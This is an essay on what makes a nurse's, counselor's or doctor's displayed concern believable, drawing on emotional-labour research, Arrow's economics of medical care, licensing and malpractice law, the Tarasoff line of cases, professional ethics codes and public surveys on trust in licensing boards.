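# What Backs a Professional's Displayed Concern, and Whether AI Systems Have an Equivalent

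## Why might a duty make a stranger's concern believable?

Nurses, doctors and counselors express concern for the people in their care as part of their job. Displayed concern means words, tone or gestures that express care, whether or not the feeling is present. A patient seldom knows whether it is. One line of thought, rooted in the economics of medicine and the sociology of the professions, holds that the patient hardly needs to know, because the law, the licensing board and the prospect of a lawsuit oblige the professional to act protectively whatever they feel. The same question has recently come up for AI systems. Chatbots also produce sentences of concern, but it is less clear who has to act on them.

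A nurse is eleven hours into a night shift. One of her patients, a man she met that evening, had surgery the day before and is breathing faster than he should. She is tired, she has seen this often, and she doesn't feel much. "I'm a little worried about your breathing," she says.

She has reported a feeling she does not have, but she has also told the man something true about his lungs and implied that she will act on it by checking him again in ten minutes, calling the doctor, or staying. Protective action is what a display of concern implies the speaker will do, such as staying, escalating, referring, warning, or treating. If the man's breathing fails at four in the morning, the protective action will matter much more to him than what she felt.

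### Showing a feeling to order

In *The Managed Heart*, a sociological study of feeling as paid work first published in 1983, Hochschild (2012) distinguished two ways of doing what the nurse did. Surface acting is showing an emotion one does not feel. The actor adjusts her face, voice and posture, and fools other people but not herself. Deep acting is trying to bring about the feeling one shows, so that the display follows more or less by itself. Hochschild describes a young man who heard that a close friend had suffered a mental breakdown, noticed that his roommate seemed more shaken than he was, and tried to feel more by picturing the friend in the hospital. The nurse is surface acting tonight because she makes no such effort. If she imagined her own father in that bed, her sentence would come closer to the truth.

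In *Clinical empathy as emotional labor in the patient-physician relationship*, Larson and Yao (2005) urged doctors to think of empathy as a kind of acting and to practise both deep and surface acting. They preferred deep acting, but accepted surface acting when a doctor cannot understand the patient in the moment. A University of Washington news release about their commentary gives the example of a doctor whose values or beliefs are entirely different from the patient's. They also argued that doctors heal more effectively when they engage in empathy. Their proposal draws on earlier research into service workers such as flight attendants and bill collectors, and the commentary should not count as evidence that patients do equally well with either kind of acting. It does show that a professor of medicine, writing with a business-school doctoral student in a leading medical journal, considered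 it sometimes proper for a doctor to display empathy without feeling it.

Hochschild was more pessimistic about how people respond to displayed feeling. Customers who know that a company trains its staff to smile learn to discount the friendliness that comes with the job. They say, "It's her job to be friendly," and count only what seems meant for them. A patient could discount a nurse's concern in the same way, reasoning that it's her job to sound worried.

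A nurse's duty can make her concern more believable because it requires more than a tone of voice. If she notices a bad sign, she is supposed to do something about it, and she can get in trouble if she doesn't. A flight attendant's smile, by contrast, commits them to little else. That concern is part of the nurse's job is a fair reason to discount it as evidence of her feelings, but it is also a reason to believe she will act on it.

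Three legal arrangements provide most of the backing for a professional's displayed concern. Through licensing, the state sets standards for entering a profession and can withdraw permission to practise. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put the interests of someone who depends on one's judgment before one's own gain. Malpractice liability requires a professional to compensate a patient harmed by care below the accepted standard. How much each requires at the bedside varies by profession and place.

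### What the patient cannot check

The man in the bed can't inspect the nurse's feelings, and he mostly can't inspect the care either. The economist Kenneth Arrow put the difficulty of inspecting care at the centre of *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), arguing that virtually everything peculiar about medicine as an industry comes from uncertainty. People learn which shops and foods are good by trying them repeatedly, but a severe illness allows few trials, and recovery is as hard to predict as falling ill was. The physician also knows far more than the patient about what a treatment may do, and both of them know it. The man with the fast breathing won't know whether the nurse helped him if he gets better, or whether anyone let him down if he gets worse.

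Arrow's ideal remedy was insurance against treatment that fails to help. In one form, the doctor's pay would depend on how much the patient benefited, so the patient would have no reason to mind that the doctor knows more. Without such insurance, the patient wants some other guarantee that the doctor is using that knowledge on the patient's behalf. Arrow argued that this want gives rise to a relationship of trust, which the doctor has a social obligation to live up to. He treated the obligation as part of what the doctor sells, though the buyer cannot thoroughly inspect it.

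People expect a physician to show a concern for the customer's welfare that nobody expects of a salesman. When Arrow wrote, physicians hardly advertised or competed openly on price. Their advice about further treatment was supposed to be independent of their own income, and treatment officially depended on the needs of the case, not the patient's money. Arrow did not think that doctors met all of these expectations, but he thought the expectations almost certainly had some influence.

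He also thought that physicians avoid appearing to seek profit because this signals to patients that they intend to act on their behalf. He wrote that the very word "profit" signals the opposite. He suggested this might help explain why only about 3 percent of American hospital beds in 1958 were in for-profit hospitals, though he allowed that subsidies to nonprofit hospitals were the simpler explanation.

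A physician's apparent lack of interest in money is weaker evidence of concern than it looks. Arrow writes that a physician cannot act, "or at least appear to act", as if out to maximize income at every moment, and a surface actor can supply that appearance. A doctor who badly wants money has good reason to seem uninterested in it, so the appearance is useful evidence for a patient only if it is hard to fake. Arrow offers limited help on what would make it hard to fake, and the bond he describes is mostly social. He explains strict entry requirements as a way to reduce the patient's uncertainty about quality, but he adds in a footnote, crediting the economist R. Kessel, that they guarantee training and not continued good performance. He gives a good account of why patients need a guarantee and why concern became part of the bargain, but he leaves open why the guarantee should hold on a particular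 night with a particular nurse.

For the sociologist Anthony Giddens, the guarantee lies in a system rather than in the individual. *The Consequences of Modernity* (Giddens, 1990) uses the term expert systems for the bodies of technical and professional knowledge that organize much of modern life. Giddens goes upstairs in his house without fear that it will collapse, though he knows very little about how architects and builders work. His faith is less in them than in the knowledge they apply, which is often backed by regulatory agencies. Most people encounter such a system only occasionally, through someone who represents it, and Giddens calls these encounters access points. Demeanour matters a lot there, as with the solemn professionalism of doctors and the stereotyped cheerfulness of cabin crews. He guesses that a crew's calm reassures passengers about as well as any number of safety statistics,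 but he says everybody understands that what they are really trusting is the system.

On this picture, the nurse's worried tone represents the hospital, and whether she feels the worry is a side issue. Giddens defines trust as confidence in a person or system that rests on faith either in someone's probity or love, or in the correctness of technical knowledge. The picture still has a gap, because the nurse might know precisely what fast breathing after surgery can mean and do nothing about it. Giddens does mention codes of ethics that the law sometimes enforces, but chiefly as a way for colleagues to keep one another trustworthy.

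We still need a reason to expect action from a person who has the knowledge but lacks the goodwill. One such reason is what *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994) calls assurance, the perception that another person's incentives will lead them to cooperate. The paper defines trust as a bias toward thinking well of another person when judging them on incomplete information. It predicted that Japanese respondents, living in a society with denser networks of committed relationships, would rely more on those relationships and less on a general faith in people. Questionnaire responses from 1,136 Japanese and 501 Americans supported most of the predictions. The Americans had more trust in people in general, while the Japanese saw more use in dealing with others through personal relations. The survey measured general attitudes, not how patients regard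 nurses, but it suggests that confidence in a person's incentives is separate from confidence in their character, and that people can have different amounts of each.

Assurance most often comes from the prospect of meeting again. *Commitment-enhancing tools in centipede games*, a later experimental paper that uses the distinction, ties assurance-based trust to relationships of high social certainty, in which people expect to go on dealing with each other. Arrow noted that patients expect to see the same physician repeatedly, and Larson, in the University of Washington release, advised them to look for long-term relationships with doctors they like. The man in the bed met his nurse at seven in the evening and may never see her again, so any assurance he has about her must come from outside the relationship. The obvious candidates are the board that licensed her and the courts.

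### The argument

Put together, these pieces give an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. What a patient mainly needs from a professional's displayed concern is the protective action that it implies.
2. The patient cannot observe whether the professional feels the concern, and often cannot judge whether the care is good.
3. Licensing, fiduciary duty and malpractice liability threaten a professional who omits the protective action with serious loss.
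4. That threat makes the protective action likely even from a professional who feels nothing.
5. Therefore the patient can reasonably rely on the displayed concern without knowing what the professional feels.

The conclusion is only about what the nurse will do. The man can reasonably plan his night around her words, but that doesn't show that her report of her feelings is true.

Some people will reject the premise that patients mainly need the action, because they disagree about what concern is for. A frightened man may want somebody to care about him, and no licensing board can order that. Arrow also pointed out that the dealings between physician and patient can have effects of the same kind as medication, which is why medical experiments use placebos. If so, a convincing display of concern may do some good even when no action follows, and treating the display as only an announcement of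 the action is a little misleading.

Anyone can look up whether the law threatens careless professionals with loss, but the argument depends mostly on the empirical claim that the threat works. That claim is in tension with the premise that patients can't judge their care. Patients who can't judge their care can't easily tell when it has failed, so they often won't know there is anything to complain about. The same ignorance that makes them need a guarantee therefore makes it harder to enforce. Someone else has to notice the failure, such as the nurse on the next shift, an inspector, or a lawyer reading the chart.

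Discussions of professional trust tend to blur two claims. The first is that people accept professional concern *because of* the safeguards. This is a descriptive claim about causes, which surveys or experiments could in principle show to be false. The second is that the safeguards *entitle* people to accept that concern. This is a normative claim, and it depends on how well the safeguards work and on what a patient has a right to want, regardless of what the patient is actually thinking.

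Either claim can hold without the other. Suppose the man believes the nurse because she has a kind face and reminds him of his sister, and he has never thought about licensing law. If the safeguards work, there is still a good reason to rely on her, though it isn't his reason. Now suppose he believes her because he is sure that hospitals always punish careless nurses, but this hospital never does. His belief in the safeguards explains his confidence but doesn't justify it.

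Arrow similarly says that the market is shaped by a belief, shared by physicians and patients, that the physician knows much more. This belief shaped the market even in the past, when the real difference may not have been large. Giddens gives reasons for acceptance that have little to do with merit. Schools teach children to respect technical knowledge, the systems mostly seem to function, and much of the time people have no real alternative. A patient on a drip at two in the morning, for example, can hardly choose between providers. Patients' acceptance of professional concern is therefore poor evidence that they are right to accept it.

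### What the threat is worth to an indifferent nurse

A simple calculation, using numbers invented for illustration, shows how a sanction could substitute for a feeling and how it could fail to.

Suppose we value the nurse's trouble in acting to protect the man at 100, since she has to get up, take the readings again, and wake a doctor who may be short with her. If she does nothing and the omission comes to light, she faces lost earnings, legal trouble and damage to her reputation, which we value at 50,000. Omissions of this kind come to light 5 percent of the time, so doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.05 × 50,000 = 2,500, compared with 100 for acting. That difference is enough to make her get up, even if she has no concern for the man.

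Suppose *C* is the cost of acting, *S* is the loss if a failure to act is discovered, and *p* is the chance of discovery. A professional who doesn't care about the stranger will still act when *p* × *S* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*S*. Here *C*/*S* is 100/50,000, so the professional acts if the chance of discovery is above 0.2 percent.

| Chance that the omission comes to light | Expected cost of doing nothing | Cost of acting | What an indifferent nurse does |
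|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 100 | Acts |
| 1% | 500 | 100 | Acts |
| 0.2% | 100 | 100 | Could go either way |
| 0.1% | 50 | 100 | Does nothing |

She would still get up if the chance of discovery, *p*, were only 5 percent, but *p* is the product of several chances. Suppose the man comes to harm in one out of five omissions, somebody looks into half of those cases, and half of those inquiries trace the harm back to her. Then *p* is already down to 5 percent, and each of the three chances could easily be smaller. Only evidence can establish the real rates of discovery and punishment.

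A nurse who cares about the man gains something by helping him, which offsets the effort of getting up. If helping is worth more than 100 to her, she acts even when nobody could ever find out. Sanctions make a difference only with nurses who care less than that. Since the man cannot tell which kind of nurse he has, a threat strong enough to move an indifferent nurse is useful to him even if most nurses would have helped without it.

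A tired nurse does not multiply probabilities, and she probably acts out of habit and training. Some people dread a small chance of ruin far more than the arithmetic warrants, and others hardly think about it. A more serious problem is that the threat gives her a reason to do whatever would look right afterwards. Suppose that for a cost of 5 the nurse can write "breathing checked" on the chart without checking, and that this cuts the chance of discovery to 0.1 percent. Her expected cost is now 5 + 50 = 55, which is less than the 100 it costs to help him. Unless the false entry carries its own penalty, the indifferent nurse fills in the chart and stays where she is. Arrow saw a milder form of this incentive in physicians. Their safest course is to give the treatment their society currently regards as best, because a compromise in quality, even one that saves the patient money, invites the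 charge that they have let him down.

### Four conditions

Backing is whatever makes protective action likely to follow a display of concern. A nurse's kindness and habits are both backing. Backing that works through incentives has further requirements, and each becomes apparent when a term in the incentive calculation has the wrong value.

Somebody identifiable has to bear the loss. If an inquiry could establish only that one of the thirty people on duty should have acted, and divided the 50,000 among them, the nurse's share would be about 1,667 and her expected loss at 5 percent about 83. That is less than 100, as it is for the other twenty-nine, so nobody has a sufficient reason to help, even if everyone may agree that the man should have had help. A guarantor is an identifiable person or body that must answer, and can be sanctioned, if the protective action does not follow. It need not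 be the person who spoke. A hospital could answer for its nurses if it has some way to get them to act.

A duty makes concern believable only if there is a real chance that a breach will be discovered. Professional practice works against this. Giddens, who was not writing about sanctions, observed that experts keep much of their work out of public view, partly because they need quiet to concentrate and partly because laypeople feel more reassured when they cannot see how much depends on luck and how often things go wrong. He thought patients would be unlikely to trust medical staff so implicitly if they knew about all the mistakes made on the wards. If he is right, the privacy that helps patients feel safe also lowers *p*, the chance of discovery, and so gives them less reason to feel safe. Colleagues and inspectors can make up the difference, but only if they check the work and the records.

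The sanction has to matter to the party that bears it. Suppose an insurer or the employer pays 49,000 of the 50,000. The nurse stands to lose 1,000, so her expected cost at 5 percent is 50, and she stays in her chair. The patient is compensated either way, so a sanction can compensate the injured while doing very little to prevent the injury. How much a sanction matters also depends on who bears it. Losing a licence is a disaster for someone who depends on it for a living but matters little to someone who retires next week, and a fine that would ruin a nurse might be trivial for a hospital.

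Finally, the party under threat needs the power to act. The nurse can watch, record and call for help, but suppose the man needs treatment that only a doctor may order. If no doctor is on call, or the doctor on call won't come, then *C* is in effect infinite and no sanction on the nurse will get him treated. The threat may even make things worse, because a nurse who expects to be held responsible for a danger she can't do anything about has a reason not to mention it. To help the man, the threat has to apply to whoever can send a doctor.

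## What must a nurse, counselor or doctor do after expressing concern?

On a Thursday, a man tells his counselor that he has decided to kill himself. He has a plan and intends to carry it out this weekend. The counselor, who works for an American clinic and has been seeing him for two months, says, "I'm worried about you."

The counselor would owe her client the same duties if she had not expressed concern, because they come from her having taken him on as a client and from what he has just told her. The same is true of doctors. Under the American Medical Association's *Opinion 1.1.1 Patient-Physician Relationships* (2026), part of its ethics code, the relationship begins when a physician starts to serve a patient's medical needs. A doctor who tells a stranger at a party that she is worried about his cough has usually taken on no duty that a court would enforce.

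Two people who voice the same concern can have different legal duties. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the church whose pastors had counseled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors, who were not licensed therapists, had no legal duty to refer him to one.

The counselor's sentence does have one legal effect, because it can serve as evidence. If the man dies and his family sues, her words will make it hard for her to claim she never noticed the danger. A professional who means to do nothing is safer keeping quiet, so the client has a modest reason to take the sentence seriously.

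### From Thursday to Monday

A counselor who tells a possibly suicidal client that she is concerned has to find out how much danger he is in. She should ask him directly how soon he means to act, whether he has what he needs to do it, whether he has tried before, who will be with him tonight, and what has kept him alive so far. The duty to ask comes mostly from the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent counselor would do in the same situation. The American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) has no rule on assessing suicide risk in its sections on the counseling relationship and confidentiality. It requires counselors to act to avoid harming their clients and leaves the method to their training. The association planned to publish a revised code in the fall of 2026.

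She also has to decide whether to tell anybody. Counselors normally keep what clients tell them confidential, and she should have explained the exceptions at the first session. Under the 2014 code, one exception applies when disclosure is needed to protect the client, or an identified other person, from serious and foreseeable harm. This lets her call the man's wife but doesn't quite require her to. The federal privacy rules for health care similarly permit a clinician to alert someone who can prevent a serious and imminent threat.

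If she doubts that the exception applies, she should consult other professionals, which she can usually do without naming him. Consultation helps the man because a colleague may see something she missed. It also helps her if a jury has to decide what a reasonable counselor would have done, because the jury will hear that another counselor agreed with her at the time.

If she decides to call, she tells the man first and involves him in the decision where possible. She reveals only the essentials. For example, she can tell his wife that he is in danger this weekend and shouldn't be alone, without mentioning what he has said about the marriage.

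She usually cannot keep him in the room. State law determines who may start an emergency psychiatric hold. In California, police officers and clinicians designated by the county can do so. If he walks out, her job is to reach somebody who can stop him, such as a crisis team, an emergency department, or the police. A doctor on a hospital ward could do more, by admitting him or changing his treatment, and so would be responsible for more.

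On Monday he is still her client, whether he is in a hospital or at home. The 2014 code forbids counselors to abandon or neglect clients and requires them to help arrange continued treatment when they go on vacation, fall ill, or end the relationship. If she isn't competent to help a suicidal client, she has to suggest someone who is. If he declines the referral, she is supposed to end the relationship, but following that rule mechanically on a Friday would leave a suicidal man with nobody. In a glossary that appears to belong to the revised code, the American Counseling Association defines abandonment as an inappropriate or arbitrary ending that puts the client at risk. By that definition, she should not close his file just because he turned down a psychiatrist.

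Doctors have a similar rule. The AMA's *1.1.5 Terminating a Patient-Physician Relationship* (2022) requires a physician who is considering withdrawing to give notice early enough for the patient to find another doctor, and to help with the transfer when appropriate. The AMA bases this rule on the physician's fiduciary responsibility. Doctors can still leave, but the rule slows their departure, which is most of what matters for a patient in danger.

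Throughout, the professional has to record what the patient or client said, what she asked, whom she consulted, and why she chose as she did. The American Counseling Association requires timely, accurate records and tells counselors to think carefully before destroying any that a court may need, such as notes on suicide. State licensing laws commonly make a false record a ground for discipline in itself, so a counselor who skips an assessment and then records one commits a second offence.

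### Who can punish her

State legislatures set up a licensing board for each profession and give it the power to grant, suspend and revoke licences. Members of the profession usually fill most of the seats. The grounds for discipline vary by state but typically include gross negligence, incompetence, practising while impaired by drink or drugs, sexual contact with a client, fraud, certain criminal convictions, breaches of confidentiality, and failure to make a legally required report. A case usually begins when a client, relative, colleague or employer complains. Investigators gather the records, and the board then drops the matter, negotiates a settlement, or holds a hearing. It can reprimand the professional, require supervised work for a time, or revoke the licence.

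Professional associations cannot stop anyone from practising. The American Counseling Association can act on ethics complaints against its own members, but it warns that a breach of its code does not necessarily amount to legal liability. The AMA (2016) likewise offers its opinions as ethics guidance, not law. The codes gain force when a body with legal authority uses them. Some state boards have written the counseling code into their regulations. *Termination of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, one board's advisory opinion for physicians, starts from the AMA's code and explains how to end a relationship without inviting a claim of abandonment.

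The man's family can sue for malpractice instead. They have to prove four things, and they lose if they fail to prove even one.

- **Duty.** The counselor owed the man professional care. Two months of sessions settle this.
- **Breach.** Her care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent counselor. Other counselors testify about what that standard was, and a bad outcome does not prove that she missed it.
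- **Causation.** Her failure led to his death. The family has to show that with proper care he would probably have lived, which means arguing about the state of mind of someone whom nobody can now question. Courts long treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the chain between the carelessness and the death. Many now make an exception where preventing suicide was part of the clinician's job.
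- **Damage.** The family suffered a loss that the court can put into money.

A malpractice claim requires damage, but professional discipline does not. Suppose the counselor shrugs, sends the man home and makes no calls, and on Saturday he changes his mind on his own. She has treated him as badly as if he had died. His family has no claim worth bringing, but a licensing board could still discipline her if someone reported what happened.

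Damages also affect the counselor differently from discipline, because others often pay them. An employer is generally liable for what employees do carelessly in the course of their work, so the family would sue the clinic along with the counselor. A liability insurer will often pay the damages and legal fees. American insurers must report malpractice payments made on behalf of an individual practitioner to a federal database, which hospitals check before they let a clinician practise there, so a payment can still affect her career. A policy may also cover her legal costs before the board, but the insurer can't restore her licence if the board revokes it.

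The law leaves almost no room for judgment when a professional suspects child abuse. Every American state requires certain professionals, including nurses, doctors and counselors, to report it. Anyone who reports in good faith is immune from lawsuits, and a professional who fails to report can face a criminal charge, usually a misdemeanor. Most states have a similar rule for the abuse of elderly or dependent adults. If the man mentioned that his brother beats a child in the house, the counselor would have to call the authorities even if she doubted it would help. There is no general equivalent for an adult who, like this man, says he wants to die.

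| Who acts | What they have to establish | Does the client have to suffer harm? | What the professional can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing board | She broke the state's rules for the profession | No | The licence, or the freedom to work unsupervised |
| Civil court | Careless care caused the injury | Yes | Damages, which an insurer or employer often pays |
| Criminal court | She failed to make a report that the law requires | No | A fine or, rarely, her liberty |
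| Professional association | A member broke the code | No | Membership |
| Employer | She broke the clinic's policy | No | Her job |

### When the danger is to someone else

The counselor would have a stronger legal duty to act if the man had threatened his girlfriend. American courts trace this duty to the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). Tatiana Tarasoff's parents alleged that Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, had told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman. Poddar did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana.

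Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go into a mental hospital for observation, and Moore told the campus police and then wrote to their chief. Officers took Poddar into custody, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tatiana. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked for the letter back, ordered the copies and Moore's notes destroyed, and directed that nobody try to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tatiana, who was in Brazil for the summer, or her parents. Poddar killed her soon after she came home.

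The trial court dismissed the suit, but the Supreme Court of California revived it against the therapists and their employer, the university. It held that when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that might mean warning the victim, notifying the police, or taking some other reasonable step. The court was ruling on whether the parents could sue, and the parties later settled, so no jury decided whether Moore and his colleagues had been careless.

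Under the common law, a person generally has no duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn the people it endangers. The court applied an established exception for people who have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, and held that treating a patient creates that kind of relationship. The campus police had no such relationship with Poddar or Tatiana, so they owed her no warning, even though they knew of the threat and had held him in custody because of it.

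Psychiatrists' organisations objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and tend to overpredict it. The majority replied that therapists need only the ordinary skill of their profession, that a mistaken judgment is not negligence, and that these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. Justice Mosk accepted liability only for that last reason. He thought it unfair to hold therapists liable for failing to predict violence when their profession predicts it so badly. His objection still has force, because a standard of care offers little guidance where competent practitioners are often wrong.

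The therapists also argued that patients will not speak freely if their therapists may repeat what they say. The court took this seriously but still ruled against them, writing that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." It told therapists to disclose only what was necessary, and to do it discreetly.

A less famous part of the judgment shows that liability can depend on which protective action a professional failed to take. A California statute made public employees immune from suit over decisions about whether to confine a mentally ill person. The parents could therefore sue over the failure to phone a warning but not over the failure to hospitalize Poddar, although hospital might have protected Tatiana better. Moore had acted on his worry, but his superior, Powelson, could call the action off. The court declined to decide whether Moore had a duty to overcome Powelson's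 decision.

When the ruling came out, many observers thought it an aberration that other states were unlikely to follow, according to *Where the Public Peril Begins* (Buckner and Firestone, 2000). Most states now have some version of the rule, but the versions differ a lot. California's legislature narrowed its version in 1985, so that a therapist is liable only when the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. In *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), the Supreme Court of Texas refused to create a duty to warn, pointing to a state statute that allows therapists to tell the police or medical staff but does not require them to. Washington's highest court extended the duty in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016) to people whom a patient might foreseeably attack, even if he has not named them as targets.

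The man with the weekend plan is a danger only to himself, and in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978) a California appeals court declined to extend *Tarasoff* to patients like him. The parents of a young woman who had killed herself had sued her psychiatrist for not warning them. The court held that he had no duty to do so, but accepted that a psychiatrist can be liable for malpractice if he fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a patient's suicide. The counselor on Thursday afternoon therefore has to do something, but calling the family is only one step that might count.

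### Care and loyalty

Fiduciary duty is the least settled of the three legal threats in the argument. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) treats it as part of what distinguishes a profession from other work, along with the sanctions and self-governance that enforce it. The AMA's ethics council says the patient-physician relationship arises mainly from a fiduciary duty, but judges have been less sure.

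The duty has two main parts, loyalty and confidentiality. The professional must not profit at the client's expense or let other interests compete with the client's, and she must not spread or exploit what the client has told her. Both parts are separate from the duty to be careful. Suppose the counselor knows a specialist who would treat the suicidal man better, but keeps him as a client because she needs the fee. She has been disloyal, even if her own care is good enough that she has not been negligent.

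In *McInerney v. MacDonald* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada took a broad view of a doctor's loyalty, in which it can require the doctor to act as well as to refrain from acting. A patient had asked her doctor for her complete file, and the doctor handed over her own notes but held back reports by earlier doctors. The court called the relationship fiduciary and derived from it a duty to let the patient see the whole file, unless seeing it was likely to harm her or somebody else.

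Four years later, a patient in Australia made much the same request and lost. In *Breen v. Williams* (1996), the High Court of Australia declined to follow the Canadian decision and held that a doctor has no general fiduciary duty to act in the patient's best interests. Fiduciary duties in Australian law are prohibitions, chiefly against taking unauthorised profits and acting under a conflict of interest. A doctor's duties to act come from contract and negligence law.

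American courts often call doctors fiduciaries but limit the legal consequences. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a patient whose cells had commercial value sued the doctor who had taken them. California's highest court held that the doctor had to disclose his research and financial interests before getting the patient's consent. It added in a footnote that the term "fiduciary" was in some respects too broad, since a physician is not the patient's financial adviser. In *Neade v. Portes* (2000), a man with chest pain died of a heart attack after his doctor had declined to refer him for a further test. His widow complained that the doctor had not disclosed his financial incentive to limit referrals. The Supreme Court of Illinois refused to let her sue for breach of fiduciary duty because the claim repeated her malpractice claim.

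Fiduciary duty therefore protects the patient less than the argument suggests. It gives the counselor a reason not to exploit the man and, in Canada, may also give her a reason to act for him. Nearly everywhere, her strongest legal reason to make the phone call on Thursday is negligence law, with possible discipline by the licensing board as a further reason.

### Whether anyone has to feel anything

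A professional could carry out every step described so far without feeling worried. If any rule required her to be worried, it would probably be in a code of ethics, because these codes can include requirements that no court could enforce.

In a 2001 report, the AMA's council said the association's original 1847 code "emphasized conduct rather than character". The first of the nine principles at the head of the current code calls for competent care "with compassion and respect for human dignity and rights". But Opinion 1.1.1, which is supposed to explain what the relationship with a patient consists of, requires commitment to the patient's good, respect, communication skills and competence, and doesn't mention compassion or empathy. The council had considered empathy. Its report on the latest amendment cites research in which empathy correlates with patients' satisfaction and outcomes, and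 a study in which doctors stressed their expertise while patients cared more about qualities such as caring and empathy. But the duty added to the rule was "to develop good communication skills".

Although feelings are a large part of counselors' work, the preamble to the American Counseling Association's 2014 code does not include compassion among its five professional values and six ethical principles. The code does regulate counselors' inner states in two places, both times to keep feelings from harming the work. Counselors may not take on friends or relatives about whom they cannot be objective. They must also watch themselves for signs of emotional problems and stop seeing clients if they are impaired. Strong affection for a client may therefore require a counselor to refer him to someone else, but feeling very little does not, provided that she does the job.

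Nurses have the most explicit rule. In *Provision 1* of the American Nurses Association's code, the nurse "practices with compassion", and the commentary adds that ethical nursing "requires compassion for all humans". Another of the *Provisions* makes the recipient of care the nurse's primary commitment. *Provision 1* could require a feeling, in which case the tired nurse who felt nothing about the man's breathing fell short of her code even though she checked on him. Compassion could also describe how she practises, and most of the commentary concerns conduct such as advocating for patients, reducing bias and treating people fairly. A disciplinary panel would have to lean toward this second reading anyway, because a patient who complained that his nurse didn't care about him would have to point to something she said, did or neglected.

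British nurses have a similar code with stronger enforcement. The Nursing and Midwifery Council, which wrote the code, is also the statutory regulator that keeps the register and can strike nurses off it. The code requires nurses to "treat people with kindness, respect and compassion", and to recognise when people are anxious or distressed and respond compassionately and politely. It mentions compassion alongside politeness, which suggests that the council means behaviour, and a nurse can probably be compassionate in this sense when told to, just as she can be polite.

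British nurses and doctors also have a professional duty of candour, which means telling patients openly when something has gone wrong with their care. In England, the organisations that employ them have a statutory duty as well. After a sufficiently serious incident, the hospital must tell the patient what happened, apologise, and follow up in writing, and failing to notify the patient can be a criminal offence. The regulations define the apology as "an expression of sorrow or regret". English law therefore requires an organisation to express concern that it cannot feel, and nobody has to establish whether the manager who signs the letter is sorry.

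## Do patients accept professional concern because of these safeguards?

The man recovering from surgery may not know that the state can revoke his nurse's licence or that a court can order the hospital to pay damages. If he believes the nurse because of these safeguards, as the descriptive claim holds, he must have at least a rough idea that they exist.

### What people know about licensing boards

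In October 2018, the polling company Harris surveyed 2,018 adults online for the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the national body for the boards that license American doctors. Of these adults, 51 percent did not know that state medical boards license and regulate doctors, and only 27 percent said they knew how to find out whether a board had ever disciplined a doctor. Harris did not use a probability sample, so the figures are approximate.

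*National Survey Shows Most Americans Are Uninformed About State Medical Boards* (AbuDagga, 2020), a newsletter article, reports more of the answers. Only 31 percent of respondents knew that a complaint about a doctor should go first to the state medical board, while 53 percent thought it should go first to somebody else, such as the AMA, a lawyer, an insurer or the doctor's own office.

People know little about the boards for other health professions either. In *In the Public Eye*, the Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy summarised surveys from 2023 and 2024 in which 60 to 70 percent of respondents were unfamiliar with what health licensing boards do. When the researchers asked people to describe what the boards do, 47 percent didn't know or gave no answer. Only 10 to 15 percent of those who had a problem with their care had contacted a board, and a common reason for not contacting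 one was not knowing they could.

Few patients, then, believe a professional because they know who would punish her and how to set the process going.

### Relying on safeguards one cannot name

Patients might rely on licensing without knowing which body issues the licenses, just as a diner relies on kitchen inspections without knowing which agency does them. The diner would probably leave if she learned that no agency inspected the kitchen.

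The 2018 poll gives this reply some support. Besides the 49 percent who correctly named the state boards, 36 percent named the wrong body, such as the AMA or a state medical society, and only 16 percent had no idea. So most people knew that somebody licenses doctors, even if they were wrong about who. But the question itself implied that somebody does, so the poll may overstate how many believed it beforehand. The physical therapy boards' surveys have a similar weakness. After reading a description of licensing boards, 92 percent of respondents called them valuable, but people readily approve of a safeguard they have just read about.

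The reply also risks being impossible to refute. If a patient can rely on safeguards without naming or thinking about them, almost anything he says is compatible with his relying on them. The reply is testable only if it implies that he would lose confidence if he learned that the safeguards were missing or weak, as the diner would.

*Findings From the Great British and Northern Ireland Botulinum Toxin Survey* reports on about 900 people who paid for cosmetic injections. About 90 percent were satisfied with their treatment, although only 35 percent were familiar with the regulations. When asked, 89 percent wanted the regulations to be stricter. Most of these patients thought the safeguards too weak but had the injections anyway, though some may have formed that opinion only afterwards.

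Safeguards could also produce trust without any belief about them. Suppose licensing keeps the worst practitioners out, so most people have decent experiences with nurses and come to trust them. The safeguards would then explain the man's confidence as drains explain his good health. This explanation differs from the one for the diner. If it is right, telling the man about the licensing board would change nothing, and abolishing the board would lower people's trust only slowly, as bad experiences accumulated.

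### Trust that varies when the safeguards don't

Every year Gallup asks Americans to rate the honesty and ethical standards of various occupations. In the December 2025 poll, 75 percent rated nurses high or very high and 57 percent rated doctors that way, according to *Nurses ranked most trusted profession again*, a notice from the nurse leaders' association AONL. Military veterans, who need no licence, came between them at 67 percent. The rating for doctors had dropped 20 points from its peak during the pandemic. Licensing and malpractice law did not weaken nearly that much in those years, so something else must have lowered the rating.

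Ratings also differ widely among people who hold the same kind of licence. In December 2023, Gallup (2024) found that 36 percent of Americans rated psychiatrists high or very high, against 78 percent for nurses. American psychiatrists are physicians, and the boards that license them also license surgeons and family doctors. If ratings depended mainly on the licence, people would probably not rate psychiatrists so far below doctors in general.

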